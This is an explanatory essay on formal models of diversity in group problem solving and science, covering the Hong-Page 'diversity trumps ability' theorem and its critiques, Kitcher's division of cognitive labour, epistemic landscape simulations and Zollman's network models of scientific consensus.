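Each random draw from this pool gives every agent some chance of selection, including agents already drawn. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* larger than *N*₁, such that a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn agents outperforms a group of the best *N*₁ agents from *N* random draws.

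The first half of the proof shows that a large enough random group almost certainly finds the best solution from every starting point. Let *m* be the probability of drawing the agent least likely to be drawn. For any solution short of the best, at least one agent can improve on it, so the chance that a single drawn agent is stuck there is at most 1 − *m*. The chance that *n* agents are all stuck there is at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

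The second half is about the group of top performers. If someone draws enough agents, the best agent will come up at least *N*₁ times, so the best *N*₁ agents will all be copies of it. By the first assumption, a copy cannot make progress where the original is stuck. The group therefore does exactly as well as the best agent does alone, and by the second assumption, that agent sometimes fails.

### An example with four solutions

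Suppose three agents search among four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table lists the solution each agent reaches from each starting point.

| Agent | From *a* | From *b* | From *c* | From *d* | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* | *d* | *c* | *d* | 0.94 |
| 2 | *b* | *b* | *d* | *d* | 0.75 |
| 3 | *a* | *d* | *c* | *d* | 0.75 |

The example meets all the assumptions. Agent 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at *c*. A second copy would get stuck there too, so two copies still average 0.94. Agents 2 and 3 are much weaker individually, but together they always reach *d*, because agent 2 moves from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, and agent 3 moves from *b* to *d*.

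In this example, diversity is guaranteed to beat ability only because the group of best agents contains the same agent twice. Most people who wanted the two best agents would choose two different ones. If they chose agents 1 and 2, that pair would also reach *d* every time, and the random group would have no advantage. But agents 2 and 3 tie for second place, and if they chose agents 1 and 3, that pair would get stuck at *c* and the random group would still win.

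Group size matters too. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be drawn. Two agents drawn at random average only about 0.92, less than agent 1 alone, because both are often copies of the same weak agent. About 98% of randomly drawn groups of ten will always reach *d*. The best ten of a hundred randomly drawn agents will almost certainly all be copies of agent 1. The theorem therefore compares a group large enough to contain every skill it needs with a group that contains only one agent's skills.

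### Thompson's critique and Page's reply

In his book *The Difference* (2007), Page wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, trivial once corrected, and unrelated to their simulation.

The error concerns solutions of equal value. The third assumption requires some agent to move away from each inferior solution, but not necessarily to a better one. If *b* and *c* are worth the same, one agent may move from *b* to *c* and another from *c* back to *b*, without anyone reaching *d*. Thompson gives an example of this kind in which no group can outperform the best agent. She repairs the theorem by assuming that no two solutions have the same value.

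Her charge that the theorem is trivial is more serious. The corrected theorem's assumptions imply that all the agents together always succeed and that the best agent alone sometimes fails, so it is no surprise that the first group wins. Thompson illustrates the role of copies with a die whose six faces stand for six agents. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce every agent at least once, and 10,000 rolls will produce the best agent more than fifty times. But an employer with six applicants cannot hire fifty of them, and she writes that to apply the theorem, the employer would have to clone the applicants in large numbers.

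She is also right that the theorem does not explain the simulation. With steps of up to 20, an agent at the second-highest point on the ring can move on only if the highest point is one of the next 20. This is true of about one in a hundred random rings of 2,000 points. On the others, every agent that reaches the second-highest point gets stuck there, which violates the theorem's third assumption.

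Page replied in the same journal in 2015. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) judge that his reply easily avoids one part of her critique, and that the problem with ties can be fixed by adding a simple condition. For example, the theorem holds if all agents rank equally good solutions in the same order and never move down that order. Hong and Page had also anticipated the complaint about copies in their 2004 paper, where they wrote that the identical agents were an artefact of the simple, finite version of the theorem, and that in a more general version the best agents are similar but need not be identical.

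This does not remove the difficulty for an employer. The theorem's conditions make high scorers similar, so it cannot show whether real applicants with high scores are similar.

### Romaniega's analysis

In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023, revised 2025), the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega lists eleven assumptions behind the theorem, several of which Hong and Page had left implicit. He shows that nine of them are enough to prove, in a few lines and without any probability theory, that all the agents working together outperform the best one working alone. The other two concern the supply of copies of agents and how agents are selected from it. He argues that the probabilistic part of the proof shows only that the random draws will produce the two groups needed for the comparison, and that the same reasoning would apply to drawing coloured stones from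 a box.

He concludes that Hong and Page did not answer their own question about hiring, which was whether 20 random applicants could outperform 20 top scorers. Their theorem compares a single top scorer with a group that has enough different members to outperform that person. He also finds a smaller mistake in their claim that if no two solutions have the same value, there must be a single best agent. Agents 2 and 3 in the example above show why this doesn't follow, since they have the same average although all four solutions differ in value. If two different agents tie for first place, the group of top performers may contain both and then do as well as any other group.

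Romaniega also objects to how the theorem treats copies of the same problem solver. Under its assumptions, a million Einsteins could achieve no more than one. Real people with identical abilities could divide up the work, or one could take over when another was tired. If copies could improve on each other's work in this way, the random group would no longer be certain to outperform the best problem solvers.

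Finally, Romaniega proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his version, agents can disagree and reach a deadlock, and a group whose members never make a solution worse but think alike about many cases beats a group with more variety and slightly less ability. He does not draw conclusions about society from this. He wants to show how much the winner depends on the choice of assumptions, and he succeeds, because his assumptions are at least as plausible as Hong and Page's.

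Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The theorem does draw attention to the easily forgotten fact that a group can get stuck only where all its members are stuck, but this follows from the definition of a local optimum and can be seen without the theorem.

### Coverage, not randomness

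The simulation is better evidence than the theorem because its ten best agents are all different and its groups are of a realistic size. Neither critique of the theorem refutes the simulation. Grim and colleagues repeated it with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes. Groups of the best agents averaged 92.53 and random groups 94.82, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. Thompson also reproduced the result, so the dispute is about why it happens.

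Thompson thinks that randomness explains the random group's success. Computer scientists have long known that procedures with a random element can be faster than any known procedure without one. She tested her explanation by building groups of ten agents with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure. Each of these groups scored below the median of 200 random groups, though they should have done better if diversity were the explanation.

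The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that her test relied on a poor measure of diversity. He proposed measuring a group's coverage, the number of different step lengths among all its members. *Landscapes and Bandits* (Huang 2023) gives the example of two agents with the heuristics (1, 6, 3) and (6, 8, 9), who have a coverage of five because 6 appears twice. Hong and Page's measure gives the highest possible diversity to (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6), because they have no number in the same position. Yet these two agents can see the same points from any position, so they have the same local optima, and neither can help when the other is stuck.

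A group can therefore have the highest possible diversity on the original measure and still cover few steps. For example, ten agents could have the heuristics (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2). Every pair differs in all three positions, but the group never takes a step longer than 10. When steps of up to 20 are available, ten random agents cover about 16 of the 20 on average. Such differences could explain Thompson's result. Singer found that groups chosen for high coverage regularly outperform random ones, which they should not do if randomness were the cause.

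Coverage also explains why the best agents do badly as a group. Grim and colleagues list the nine best agents on ten landscapes. On the first landscape, all nine have steps of 4 and 12, and together they cover only five of the twelve possible steps. Nine random agents would cover about eleven. The nine best heuristics use only three sets of numbers, in different orders. For example, (12, 4, 5), (12, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 12) are three of the nine. On another landscape, the nine best use only two sets. The simulation therefore contains a milder form of the copying that Thompson and Romaniega found in the theorem. Hong and Page counted each ordering as a separate agent, so rearrangements of the same few steps filled most of the places in the top group.

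Greater coverage leaves a group with fewer points where it can get stuck. On a random landscape, a point is a local optimum for a group if it has a higher value than every point the group can reach from it in one move. With three possible steps, the point has to be the highest of four, which happens a quarter of the time. With eleven, it has to be the highest of twelve, so only about one point in twelve is a local optimum, and those points tend to have high values.

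Singer's argument defends the claim that diversity explains the result, but only for one kind of cognitive diversity, the number of different moves a group can make. It also implies that an employer who knows what each applicant can do would do better to look for people whose methods the group lacks than to choose at random. Hong and Page similarly wrote that a person's value to a group depends on how much that person can improve on what the others find, and that differences in thinking may predict this better than test scores do.

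### Ability that carries over to new problems

Many readers have taken Hong and Page to show that diverse groups outperform experts. Page's publisher advertised *The Difference* in those terms, and one writer on medicine, whom Grim and colleagues criticise, used the model to argue that doctors should move away from evidence-based medicine. Hong and Page themselves mostly avoided the word "expert", and Grim and colleagues show that they were right to.

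The best agents in the simulation have no ability that carries over to new problems, whereas an expert on fuel consumption who can judge this year's cars should also be able to judge next year's. Because the values on the ring are random, we can't predict from one landscape which steps will work well on another. In the list of top agents, steps of 4 and 12 appear in all nine heuristics on the first landscape and in none on the second or third. Across 100 landscapes, each of the twelve steps appeared among the top agents about equally often. Grim and colleagues suggest calling these agents "luckiest" rather than "best".

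Hong and Page selected the top agents in an odd way. They ran every agent from every point on the ring, so they tested the agents on the same problem the group was about to solve. An employer can only test applicants on past problems. If those were unrelated to the new problem, the top scorers would have no advantage on it, and because they share so many steps, they would probably do even worse as a group than the simulation suggests.

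Grim and colleagues therefore made smoother landscapes, on which nearby points have similar values, so the ring has broad hills and valleys. On the original landscape, a point's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values, which makes the landscape as rugged as possible. A doctor adjusting the dose of one drug is searching a smooth landscape, since 21 milligrams usually works about as well as 20. A doctor looking for the best combination of several drugs may face a more rugged one, because replacing one drug can make a helpful mixture harmful.

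Some heuristics were reliably good on smooth landscapes. An agent that did well on one tended to do well on others that were equally smooth, so it can reasonably be called an expert. Groups of these experts usually outperformed random groups on smooth landscapes, but random groups kept their advantage on rugged ones. According to Huang, trying as many different moves as possible helps when values are unpredictable. On a smooth landscape, certain step lengths get an agent past the lower hills to the highest one, and a group of experts has those step lengths.

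Which group did better also depended on how the members worked together and how many heuristics were available. Hong and Page had reported no apparent difference between agents searching in turn and searching at the same time, but they had tested only random landscapes.

Most research problems have some structure. Otherwise training would be useless, because nothing a chemist learned from one reaction would help with the next. The smoother landscapes are therefore a better model of ordinary work within an established field. The rugged ones may be closer to problems on which experts have repeatedly failed and have exhausted their shared methods. But nobody has measured how rugged real research problems are, so a funding agency cannot use the model to determine which kind it is facing.

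Other modellers are more sceptical. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated and analysed Hong and Page's simulations, including a variant whose solutions are strings of ones and zeros. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, points out that researchers have rarely studied the question in a radically different framework. This is a weakness because variations on a single model tend to share its peculiarities.

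The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a more modest conclusion that survives these criticisms. A coach choosing a relay team picks the fastest runners, but the claim that the best group for any task consists of the best individuals is not true by definition. Hong and Page's simulation shows this by describing a coherent way for a group to solve problems in which the claim fails, and one such example is enough even if it is artificial.

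### What the model leaves out

The agents in the simulation have no gender, ethnicity, class or nationality. Hong and Page say that their paper is only about cognitive diversity. They think it plausible that social identity influences how a person approaches a problem, but they did not model this. They also warn that demographically diverse groups often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust.

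Others have applied the result less carefully. Grim and colleagues cite papers that use it as evidence that computer science, engineering and biomedicine would make more progress if they recruited more people from under-represented groups. In *Fisher v. University of Texas*, a US Supreme Court case about race in university admissions, lawyers relied on it in a brief supporting diversity in the armed forces. But the model cannot show that people from different social categories bring different methods to a problem, or that the gain from these methods outweighs any friction.

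The model has no value diversity either, because all the agents agree on how good each solution is. The mammogram panel could not have worked in relay like this, because its members might have disagreed about whether a change was an improvement. Romaniega makes the same criticism of people who apply the theorem to politics, where voters seldom agree on what counts as a good outcome.

Even the model's picture of cognitive diversity is incomplete. The agents never explain anything to one another and never learn a new step. Huang adds that they always judge a solution's value correctly, so they gain nothing by checking one another's work, and that they have unlimited time and money to search. In a real laboratory, two people with the same training can catch each other's errors, share the work and understand each other easily, but the model gives similar people none of these advantages. Huang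 has since built a combined model that includes measurement errors and distrust between social groups.

Hong and Page recognised that people who represent a problem differently may not understand one another's solutions. They suggested that firms could hire people who describe a problem the same way but search for solutions differently. That might suit a team of engineers, but it would have excluded the bus driver from the blood-pressure team, because her contribution was to describe the problem differently.

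The blood-pressure team before she joined also shows how far demographic diversity can be from what the model measures. Its six members were demographically diverse but had the same training, so in Hong and Page's simulation they would be agents with nearly the same three steps and would all get stuck at the same points.

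## Models of exploration: how scientists spread over possible approaches

In Hong and Page's simulation, group members pass around a single solution until nobody can improve it. Scientists in different laboratories rarely work this way. Each laboratory chooses its own approach, and if they all choose the one that looks best, nobody finds out what the other approaches would have achieved. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a community can fail in this way even when every member is reasonable.

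One of Kitcher's illustrations is the end of the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Nearly every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in 1774, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. Kitcher imagines that the evidence supported it by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on a day in 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If chemists always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result. Anyone responsible for the progress of chemistry would have wanted some chemists working on each theory, because such evenly balanced evidence could easily shift back.

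### Ten chemists and two methods

Suppose ten chemists want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If *n* chemists use a method, its chance of success is 0.8*n*/(*n* + 1) for method 1 and 0.4*n*/(*n* + 1) for method 2, and the methods succeed or fail independently. Each additional chemist raises a method's chance by less than the one before. The first gives method 1 a chance of 0.4, the second adds 0.13 and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

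Method 1 is twice as good for any given number of people, so a chemist who compares the methods on their merits will choose it. If all ten chemists do so, they have a 0.73 chance of finding the structure. If three of them use method 2 instead, method 1 still has a 0.7 chance of success, and method 2 has a 0.3 chance. The community then fails only if both methods fail, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its chance of success is 0.79, and no other split does better.

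Kitcher thought ambition could bring about such a split without anyone planning it. In his model, the chemists want a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it.

| Chemists on methods 1 and 2 | Community's chance of success | Chance of a prize for each chemist on method 1 | Chance of a prize for each chemist on method 2 |
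|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.727 | 0.073 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.776 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.788 | 0.089 | 0.133 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.790 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.786 | 0.114 | 0.080 |

If all ten scientists start on method 1, the first to switch to method 2 raises her chance of a prize from 0.073 to 0.2. The second raises his from 0.08 to 0.133, and the third from 0.089 to 0.1. A fourth would lower his chance from 0.1 to 0.08, so he stays. The three on method 2 stay too, because any one of them who went back would lower their chance from 0.1 to 0.089.

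These figures assume that each group gets a prize if both methods succeed. If the two groups had to share one prize, the chemists would settle at eight and two, which is almost as good for the community. Self-interest does not usually produce exactly the best split for the community, but in Kitcher's calculations competition comes close when the methods are about equally promising.

The ten chemists could all have the same training, values and social background. The argument therefore supports variety in what scientists do, but it weakens the case that a community needs varied people to achieve that variety.

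Competition does not always spread scientists across methods, because some methods need a minimum number of people. If method 2 needed at least three people to achieve anything, the first chemist to switch to it alone would give up any chance of a prize, so nobody would switch. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory head could solve this by switching and taking students along. Three people who switched together would each raise their chance of a prize from 0.073 to 0.1.

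The chemists also have to judge the methods' prospects roughly correctly. Suppose they all learned from the same textbook that method 2 is nearly hopeless, and they put its chance at 0.05*n*/(*n* + 1). They would expect the first chemist to switch to method 2 to have a 0.025 chance of a prize, when the true figure is 0.2, so none of them would switch. A chemist who trained elsewhere and never learned to dismiss method 2 might try it. Cognitive diversity can help here where competition cannot, because competition spreads people only over approaches they already take seriously.

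Ambition can also tempt people to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the threat of a ruined reputation deters fraud only if detection is likely. It took twelve years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim to have linked the MMR vaccine to autism.

### When to give up on a theory

Kitcher applies similar reasoning to rival theories, and his formula implies a point at which a community should stop dividing its efforts. Suppose one of two theories is true, and their probabilities are *q*₁ and *q*₂, with *q*₁ the larger. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses *u*₁. Putting everyone on the favourite therefore has an expected value of (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If the community divides and gives both theories a proper chance, the true one overcomes its current problems with probability *p*. That settles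 the matter, which is worth *u*₂, a smaller gain than *u*₁. Dividing is better if

*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁.

If *p* is 0.6 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, it is better to divide scientists between the two theories until the probability of the favoured theory reaches 0.65. By these figures, the chemists of 1787 should certainly have divided. Virologists who were 99 per cent sure that HIV causes AIDS had no such reason to keep a team working on Peter Duesberg's alternative.

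### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) models more open-ended research than the race between Kitcher's chemists, who know their options in advance and stop when somebody finds the structure. Its scientists learn what an approach is worth only by trying it, and one discovery does not end the search. An approach is a combination of a research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The landscape is a grid of 10,201 approaches, with similar ones next to each other. Most are worthless, but two hills rise smoothly to peaks of high value. The scientists start in the worthless area and move to neighbouring squares.

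The agents differ in how they respond to each other's work. A follower looks at the eight squares around it and moves to one that another agent has already tried, if that square is better than its own. It tries something new only if there is no such square. A maverick prefers untried squares and turns back when the value falls.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 of 100 runs, taking 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured the share of valuable approaches that at least one scientist had tried. This share reached 17 per cent in 1,000 rounds with 400 followers, and 90 per cent in 200 rounds with 400 mavericks.

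Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share from 17 to 28 per cent. The same ten added less to a smaller community of followers, so Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks were leading followers to approaches they would not have found alone. They concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks, although communities made up only of mavericks did better in their model. They argued that mavericks cost more because they cannot borrow their neighbours' techniques and equipment. This is plausible, but the model does not include cost.

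### An error in the program

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosophers Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), reports mistakes in the program behind these results. A follower was supposed to move to a square that had already been tried only if that square was better than its own, but the program also let it move to one that was equally good. A lone follower on worthless ground would therefore take one step, go back to the equally good square it had just left, and repeat these two moves for the rest of the simulation. Another mistake made the baseline agents, which ignored everyone else's work, stand still 98 per cent of the time on worthless ground.

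With the rule corrected, 100 followers tried 23 per cent of the valuable approaches, up from 7 per cent in the original. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks, the followers' share fell slightly, to 21 per cent, so the whole improvement came from what the mavericks found themselves. The followers seemed to hinder the mavericks, because 50 mavericks tried 19 per cent of the valuable approaches alongside 100 followers but only 12 per cent alongside 400.

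Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "division of cognitive labour". Scientists may work on different approaches, or they may choose their approaches in different ways. Kitcher's chemists work on different approaches but choose them in the same way. The same is true of a community made up entirely of mavericks, who all follow one rule that leads them to different approaches.

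Alexander and colleagues also tested another uniform community, a "swarm" based on models of how fish and birds move in groups. Its members turn away from anyone who gets too close and otherwise head in the same direction as those nearby. In communities of more than about thirty, mavericks lost their advantage over the swarm in finding the peaks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because members of the swarm had a small chance of guessing the way to the nearest peak. Alexander and colleagues also found that learning from others on more rugged landscapes helps only in particular circumstances, which scientists may be unable to recognise.

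### Explorers and extractors

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, thinks the fault lies in how Weisberg and Muldoon portrayed cautious scientists. These scientists, called followers, spend much of their time repeating work already done. Repetition is worthless in the model because every result is correct the first time. In real research it can expose mistakes, but few scientists make a career of it. Thoma's cautious scientists, called extractors, do new work as close as possible to the best work nearby. Her explorers move as far as they can from what others have done.

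A 2013 draft of this work, Thoma's *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, gives results for communities of forty agents. When agents could see and reach only neighbouring squares, all-explorer communities again did best for most of the search. After 50 rounds they had found 14.9 per cent of the total value, against 8.3 per cent for an even mix and 1.4 per cent for all-extractor communities. But when agents could see and reach squares three or more steps away, some mixture did better than either uniform community at every stage. The best mixture changed over time. With a reach of two steps, it had 70 per cent explorers after 100 rounds and 30 per cent after 300, presumably because by then most of the remaining work was on hills already found.

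Thoma concludes that mixing strategies helps only if scientists know about work unlike their own and can change direction. The history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR fits this conclusion. In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica noticed strange repeated sequences in the DNA of microbes from Spanish salt marshes, but few other biologists took an interest. In 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned a related bacterial protein into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. Laboratories that had never studied such microbes were able to adopt it quickly because they had heard about it and already had most of the necessary skills.

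In the mixed communities, explorers themselves found less of value than extractors did. Thoma therefore doubts that such a mixture would arise without a special reward for novelty, and Kitcher's equal shares would not be enough to produce it.

### Copying success

Scientists can also adopt the whole approach of a distant colleague. The philosopher Jingyi Wu found in 2024 that a community may do better if its members don't always pick the best approach they know of. In Wu's model an approach is a string of twenty yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several of the others, so the landscape has many peaks. Agents try to improve their approach by changing one choice at a time, but every few rounds they instead look at their contacts' approaches. In one community they copy the best approach they see, and in another they copy a random one that is better than their own. The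 community that copied the best was ahead at first, but the other usually ended up with a better approach.

For example, suppose a community has three approaches, worth 50, 60 and 70. Small improvements could raise the second to 90 but the third only to 75. If everyone copies the best approach, they move to the third and get stuck at 75, a local optimum. If they instead copy any approach better than their own, some of those at 50 move to 60 and, with enough time, improve it to 90, which the others then copy. This is transient diversity, or variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options.

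The advantage was less reliable when agents copied one another every round, because they had little time to develop a middling approach. Members of mixed communities had little incentive to do anything but copy the best, since those who did so did well early on and later adopted what the others had found.

In all these models, agents who try an approach learn exactly what it is worth. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, dropped this assumption. In their 2,301 simulations, each agent collects data from an artificial world and fits a small neural network to the data as its theory. Agents exchange data and copy parts of one another's theories. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, but Louis and Dubova can compare it with the artificial world. The agents consistently overrated their theories, especially in complex worlds.

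When agents had a stronger success bias, meaning a stronger tendency to copy theories that appear successful, the worst theories tended to be better (a correlation of 0.36), the best theories tended to be worse (−0.57), and the average was slightly worse. Agents studying the same part of the world also ended up with more similar theories. Success bias can do harm partly because flexible networks, like curves with too many parameters, can look excellent by fitting random errors, and other agents then copy them. Louis and Dubova then had a program search for the settings that made theories look most successful. Compared with random settings, the ones it chose ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for real success.

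How much this matters depends on the problem. Physicists who want one good theory of dark matter lose a lot if the best theories get worse, while hospitals that treat a common infection may gain more from getting rid of the worst methods. Louis and Dubova warn that their results may apply little to real science, where nobody knows precisely how complex the world is. All the agents in each simulation also had the same degree of success bias, so the results don't show how a group with varying degrees of bias would do.

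AI systems could similarly reduce variety if they give every research group the same advice. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) modelled this in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, using a landscape like Wu's. Their AI system advises groups on ten of the twenty choices by recommending whatever the most successful group is doing. This reduced the variety of approaches by about a quarter on average. It improved final results only under narrow conditions, chiefly when those ten choices hardly interacted with the other ten and groups did not consult the system too often. Advice tailored to each group helped under a wider range of conditions, but the main version of that model assumes that the system has complete information about each group's approach and predicts the effect of any change perfectly. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026)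 argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from teams of differing AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. Their argument relies partly on Hong and Page's theorem and on Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, so it has the problems of both.

### Varied strategies and varied backgrounds

*Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a survey of earlier models, attributes many of the benefits of dividing research to diversity among the agents. But the models support variety in what agents do more strongly than differences among the agents themselves. Within each of three groups, Kitcher's chemists, a community of mavericks and Wu's random copiers, all the agents follow the same rule and still end up working on different things. Thoma's mixture of explorers and extractors is the best case for varied strategies, and it depends on how far scientists can see and move.

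The agents in these models, like Hong and Page's, have no social categories, but their starting points could represent social background. The simulations usually scatter agents at random, whereas scientists who trained in the same few departments start close together. Wu suggests that members of different social groups may start in different places, and that an approach from a marginalised group may look poor at first because nobody has had the money to develop it. If so, recruiting from more groups would widen the search, but much of the gain would disappear if the newcomers soon switched to the mainstream approach.

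Establishing whether people from different groups start in different places requires empirical evidence rather than simulation. Koning and colleagues' study of patents suggests that male and female inventors differ somewhat in their choice of medical topics. It does not show that they differ in their methods, or that either sex is more inclined to explore.

Background may also affect who can risk exploring. A professor with a permanent post can keep the job through several fruitless years, but outsiders on insecure contracts, as in Fehr's example, may need a publishable result before their contracts end.

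## Network models: early consensus, trust and conformity

A good treatment can fail to help its first few patients by chance, and if every scientist hears about these failures, they may all abandon it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied this danger since 2007 with models in which scientists gather uncertain evidence and share it through a network. Other modellers have added social groups to his networks, so the extended models, unlike Hong and Page's, can represent demographic diversity.

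### Ulcers and bacteria

Zollman's main example is the history of stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century doctors had two explanations for them, bacteria and excess acid, and several researchers reported seeing bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. He concluded that the earlier sightings came from contaminated samples, and for the next twenty years few researchers looked for bacteria. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently successfully, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured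 himself with antibiotics. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers.

Palmer had not used the stain that shows the bacterium best, a silver stain that pathologists mainly used for nerve tissue. Zollman thinks the trouble was that nearly all researchers believed Palmer's study at once, so hardly anyone continued the work that would have exposed the mistake. He does not blame them for believing such a large and careful study.

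The history may not fit this account. In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann analysed medical publications from the ten years before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely dropped the bacterial hypothesis. Palmer's mistake also wasn't bad luck, since a hundred more laboratories using his stain would probably have missed the bacterium too. The field needed someone with a different technique, a form of cognitive diversity that Zollman's model leaves out.

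### How one bad result can end an inquiry

Zollman's model uses a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines with unknown success rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Doctors choosing between two treatments are in a similar position.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simplest version in detail. Every doctor knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is either somewhat better or somewhat worse. Each doctor has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. She uses B if her credence is above 0.5 and A if it is below. She then updates her credence by Bayes' theorem, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with.

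Suppose B works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and a doctor has a credence of 0.6 in the higher rate. She gives B to ten patients and it works for four. This result is 4/9 as probable if B is the better treatment as it is if B is the worse one, because

(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) ÷ (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4/9.

Her odds that B is better were 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 4/9 gives 0.67, which is a credence of 0.4, so she goes back to A. She learns nothing about B from using A, because she already knows how often A works. Yet B could easily be the better treatment. Even if it works 60 per cent of the time, about one in six batches of ten patients will have four successes or fewer.

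Now suppose she was the first to try B, and all her colleagues hear the result before trying it themselves. Anyone who began with a credence below about 0.69 will end up below 0.5. If that includes everyone, nobody will use B again, so there will be no new evidence to correct the mistake. A single doctor who started out more confident is enough to prevent this. In the table, the third doctor keeps using B, and it works for seven of her next ten patients.

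| Doctor | Credence at the start | After hearing of 4 successes in 10 | Next treatment | After hearing of 7 more successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.35 | A | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.57 | B | 0.87 |

The third doctor's results bring the other two back to B. All three reason in the same way, and only their starting beliefs differ.

People who share only their conclusions can go wrong even sooner. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives the example of people who take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The first three people all say "red", and the fourth then draws two blue marbles and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two red marbles, which balances or outweighs the fourth person's draw, and the other announcements add a little more support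 for red. So the fourth person says "red" too, as does everyone afterwards, and the group never learns about the two blue marbles, as it would have if people had announced their draws. The doctors share their data but can still fail, because their beliefs determine what data they collect.

### Fewer contacts or firmer opinions

Zollman compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with a ring, in which each scientist sees only the results of two neighbours. Complete networks agreed sooner, but rings were more likely to agree on the better option. In a ring of ten doctors, the first doctor's bad result would reach only two others. The other seven would judge B for themselves, and if some of them used it successfully, the news would gradually spread back round the ring.

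Firm opinions can have the same effect. In a more elaborate version of the model, scientists consider every possible success rate, and the strength of an opinion works like a number of imaginary past trials. Suppose two doctors both estimate that a treatment works half the time, and both then see eight successes in twelve patients. If the first doctor's opinion is equivalent to having seen four successes and four failures, her estimate rises to 12/20, or 0.6. If the second doctor's is equivalent to having seen fifty of each, his rises only to 58/112, or about 0.52. Doctors with opinions as strong as his would not abandon a treatment after one batch of bad results.

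When Zollman gave scientists extremely firm opinions, complete networks did better than rings. Scientists in complete networks no longer gave up on an option too soon, and they saw enough evidence to change their minds eventually. Sparse communication or stubbornness alone could protect the better option, but in rings of stubborn scientists, evidence arrived so slowly that many communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds of experiments. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which should give way to agreement once scientists have tested the options. In his model, this diversity requires different starting beliefs, but not different methods of reasoning or social backgrounds.

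### Hard problems and easy ones

Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the two options succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, so in a batch of 1,000 trials the better option produced one more success on average, while chance typically moved the total by about 16.

With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was larger when scientists ran fewer trials and smaller in bigger communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's nearly equal options, the ring found the better option every time and the complete network 99.1 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

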